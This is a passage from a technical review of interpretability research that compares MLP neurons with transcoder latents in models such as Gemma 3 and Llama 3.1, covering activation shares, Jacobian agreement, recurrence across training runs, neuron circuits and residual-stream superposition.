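| Gemma 3 1B | 27% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 46% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer | 43% | 35% |

The share usually rises with depth. Two-thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, with the looser threshold of 0.6, it ranges from 58% in the 1B to 83% in the 27B model. Averaged over the second half of the layers with the stricter threshold, it exceeds 50% in seven of the 13 transcoders. The claim that neuron features account for about half of late-layer activity therefore holds up reasonably well, though it depends on the transcoder and the threshold.

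Neuron features account for such a high share of activations because they are active more than ten times as often as other latents. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, they make up 64% of activations but only 9% of the dictionary. Weighting by activations favours common features, but theory suggests that rare features are the most likely to be in superposition, and we would expect to find those in the other 91% of the dictionary.

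A neuron feature can also be narrower than its neuron. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, neuron features were active about a third as often as their neurons, even when a neuron counted as active only if it was among the 32 strongest. The transcoder for Gemma 3 27B had about 97,000 neuron features in one layer with 21,504 neurons, which is more than two on average for each sign of each neuron. Some of these features may split one meaning into fragments and others may separate meanings that share a neuron, but we can't distinguish the two cases by matching weights alone.

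Ye and colleagues found less overlap. They compared only write directions, in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, where 66% of transcoder latents had no neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.3 and only 3% had one above 0.9. About a quarter of the unmatched latents still seemed to represent a concept, so the transcoder had either separated concepts that share neurons or learned some that the MLP doesn't use.

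### Agreement with the MLP's Jacobian

Comparing the latents' Jacobians with the MLP's is one way to distinguish these possibilities. A transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of $D_i r_i^T$ over its active latents, where $r_i$ is a latent's read direction and $D_i$ its write direction. Shabalin and Piotrowski could therefore check which latents account for the overall cosine similarity of about 0.3 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

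| Latents included | Similarity to the MLP's Jacobian |
|---|---|
| All active latents | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All other latents | about 0.05 |

The other latents therefore add almost nothing to the match. A latent that evenly combined four equally responsive neurons with orthogonal directions would match the MLP as well as a copy of any one of those neurons would, so the other latents' small contribution isn't just due to the MLP's Jacobian being a sum over neurons.

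But a correct latent can score badly if its neurons are heavily shared. In the four-neuron layer that computes six ANDs, suppose only A and B are active. The first neuron also responds to C and the second to D, so the layer's Jacobian is

$$w_1(1,1,1,0) + w_2(1,1,0,1),$$

where the brackets list the responses to A, B, C and D. The correct latent for this pair, $\text{ReLU}(A+B-1)$, has the Jacobian $(w_1 + w_2)(1,1,0,0)$. If the write directions are at right angles, the cosine is $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.82. If each neuron read 50 features instead of three, it would be $\sqrt{2/50}$, or 0.2.

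The result is therefore strong evidence that most non-neuron latents don't describe how this MLP responds locally, but weaker evidence that the MLP has no features in superposition. Shabalin and Piotrowski also note that they tested only small changes, not interventions that switch a feature on or off.

Feucht and colleagues traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy from about 94% to 24%. Shabalin and Piotrowski later found 87 transcoder latents that write to the same subspace, most of them closely aligned with neurons. Removing all 87 latents reduced accuracy to 31%.

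Removing only the 63 best-aligned latents reduced it to 75%. Removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect, and Shabalin and Piotrowski consider them artefacts of training. That conclusion seems premature, because removing them together with the 63 made a large difference. They may instead be partly redundant with the neuron features.

### Which latents recur across training runs

If a latent corresponds to something real in the MLP, a second transcoder trained from a different random start should learn it too. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B and counted a latent as recurring if both of its directions had a close match in the other run.

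| Latents in the dictionary | Recurring | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary 32 times wider only about doubled the number of recurring latents, which levelled off close to 20,480, the number of signed neurons in the layer. In the smaller dictionaries, most recurring latents were neuron features. The pattern was similar in SAEs on the same layer's MLP output, where 83% of neuron features recurred but only about 1% of other latents did.

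However, the result depends on how researchers train the transcoder. With JumpReLU, about 67,000 of a dictionary's 262,000 latents recurred, and at most a fifth of those could have been neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge this group but don't explain it. It is a significant exception to their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, especially since the Gemma Scope transcoders also use JumpReLU.

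A latent may also fail to recur because it retains much of its random starting direction. In a TopK transcoder, the read directions of non-neuron latents had a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting directions, while neuron latents kept almost nothing of theirs. Initializing every latent to a neuron's read direction raised the share that ended up close to such a direction from 11% to 92%. The features a transcoder appears to find therefore depend heavily on its initialization.

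Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new MLP with the same design and width to imitate one from Gemma 3 4B. The new MLP recovered only 73% of the original neurons by the 0.7 criterion, even though all the original neurons were real. Real units therefore don't always recur, so a latent's instability is a reason to suspect that it is an artefact but doesn't prove it.

### Reconstruction error and effect on predictions

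Transcoders reconstruct the MLP output better than neurons do when both are limited to a few active units. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave a worse reconstruction than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute this partly to the normalisation that Gemma applies after its MLPs, which amplifies the mismatch.

They then trained one linear map per layer to correct the output of the selected neurons. With this correction, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, as measured by KL divergence, but the neurons' reconstruction error was still substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in other models.

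Both results can be true because a transcoder can use many latents to improve reconstruction accuracy in ways that don't affect next-token predictions. Additional corrections to the neurons also reduced reconstruction error without improving the predictions.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the neurons' correction partly to preserve the model's predictions and didn't give the transcoders the same correction. Some of the neurons' advantage could come from that training. To isolate the effect of the units, we would have to correct both in the same way.

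The transcoders also produced better attribution graphs in some cases. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons, meaning more of the influence on a prediction ran through identifiable units. Shabalin and Piotrowski's own TopK transcoders didn't have this advantage. People who have to read the graph may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for a more compact one.

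### Where dictionaries still help

The choice between neurons and latents also depends on the researcher's goal. On 113 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment or programming languages, the best single neuron matched or beat the best single latent in all eight models tested. The neurons' average AUC was 0.856 against 0.845 for latents in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.851 against 0.780 in Gemma 2 2B.

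Rare two-word phrases were the main exception. Transcoders often had a latent dedicated to such a phrase, while dense models almost never had a dedicated neuron, as the phrase test showed. Neurons also did worse than latents at sorting examples from their full range of activations, and two latents for "red" were cleaner than any of the three neurons behind them. Cases like these originally motivated learned dictionaries.

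In attribution graphs, neuron features made up at most a third of the nodes in the first third of the layers, but at least 40% in the last third for every transcoder tested except one. The early-layer share usually fell when the researchers kept only the most influential nodes. This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that Pythia models have neurons shared by many features in early layers and more dedicated neurons in later ones.

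Shabalin and Piotrowski caution that they studied mostly English text and base models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and that their 13 transcoders were all for dense models. They doubt that dictionaries can resolve superposition within a single MLP layer, but are uncertain what their results imply for computation in superposition. They recommend comparing every dictionary with thresholded, sign-split neurons, and avoiding transcoders with fewer than four times as many latents as the layer has neurons.

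### Small circuits can still share neurons

We would expect small circuits from some kinds of superposition too, so a 200-neuron circuit does not show that features mostly have their own neurons.

In the four-neuron layer, if every test sentence contains A and the task is to detect whether B is also present, the first two neurons are enough. The other two can be fixed at their averages, so the circuit has perfect faithfulness with half of the layer's neurons. Yet each neuron in the circuit takes part in three of the six ANDs, which the test doesn't reveal because it covers only one of them.

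A small circuit is evidence against the opposite extreme, in which every neuron contributes a little to every feature, as in the dense networks Newgas trained. If Llama computed agreement that way, 200 of its 458,752 neurons would be unlikely to reproduce its choices. This suggests that the model doesn't spread each feature across all its neurons, though a single neuron could still serve many features.

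In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for small groups of neurons without choosing the tasks in advance. They recorded which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mattered most on ten million prompts and grouped neurons that often mattered together. They then tested each group on new prompts, both by removing it and by keeping it while removing almost all other neurons in the same layers.

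One group of six neurons, in six layers with 86,016 neurons in total, makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Removing all six changed the next-token distribution by a median KL divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six, plus four neurons that rank among the most important on more than 20% of all prompts, changed it by 0.053. The six neurons partly duplicate one another, so removing any one made almost no difference.

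Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They passed in at least 12 layers on 3.3% of prompts. These results are evidence of reusable neuron groups, but they leave most of the model's behaviour unexplained. Shilov and colleagues note that the method may miss groups, particularly because it covers only the last token position.

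We can't tell from their results how much the groups overlap either, because at each level of detail the algorithm puts a neuron in only one group, even if the neuron takes part in several mechanisms. To measure neuron superposition, we would need to find many circuits independently and count how often the same neuron appears in unrelated ones. We would also have to check that it does a different job in each.

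### Why this does not carry over to the residual stream

All of these comparisons depend on the privileged basis of the MLP neurons, which lets researchers use the neurons directly instead of learning a dictionary. The residual stream has no such basis. Its raw coordinates are equivalent to the MLP output coordinates that made agreement circuits 100 times larger, so there is no reason to expect thresholding them to help.

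As in the GPT-2 small example, the residual stream would still be in superposition even if every MLP neuron were perfectly monosemantic. Halfway through the 34 layers of Gemma 3 4B, 174,080 neurons have written to the stream's 2,560 dimensions, or 68 neurons per dimension. We would know what each neuron's write direction represented, but a later neuron would still read many of these directions at once, and they would interfere with each other.

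Neuron circuits partly avoid this problem because they use activations recorded before the residual stream mixes them together, so the stream doesn't have to be decoded to identify the active neurons. But the connections between neurons still pass through the stream, and so do features that come from attention or build up over several layers. Finding the directions that represent those features at a given layer requires another method, and an SAE on the residual stream is one attempt. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't study such SAEs, so their finding that many latents correspond to individual neurons is not evidence about the latents in Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream.
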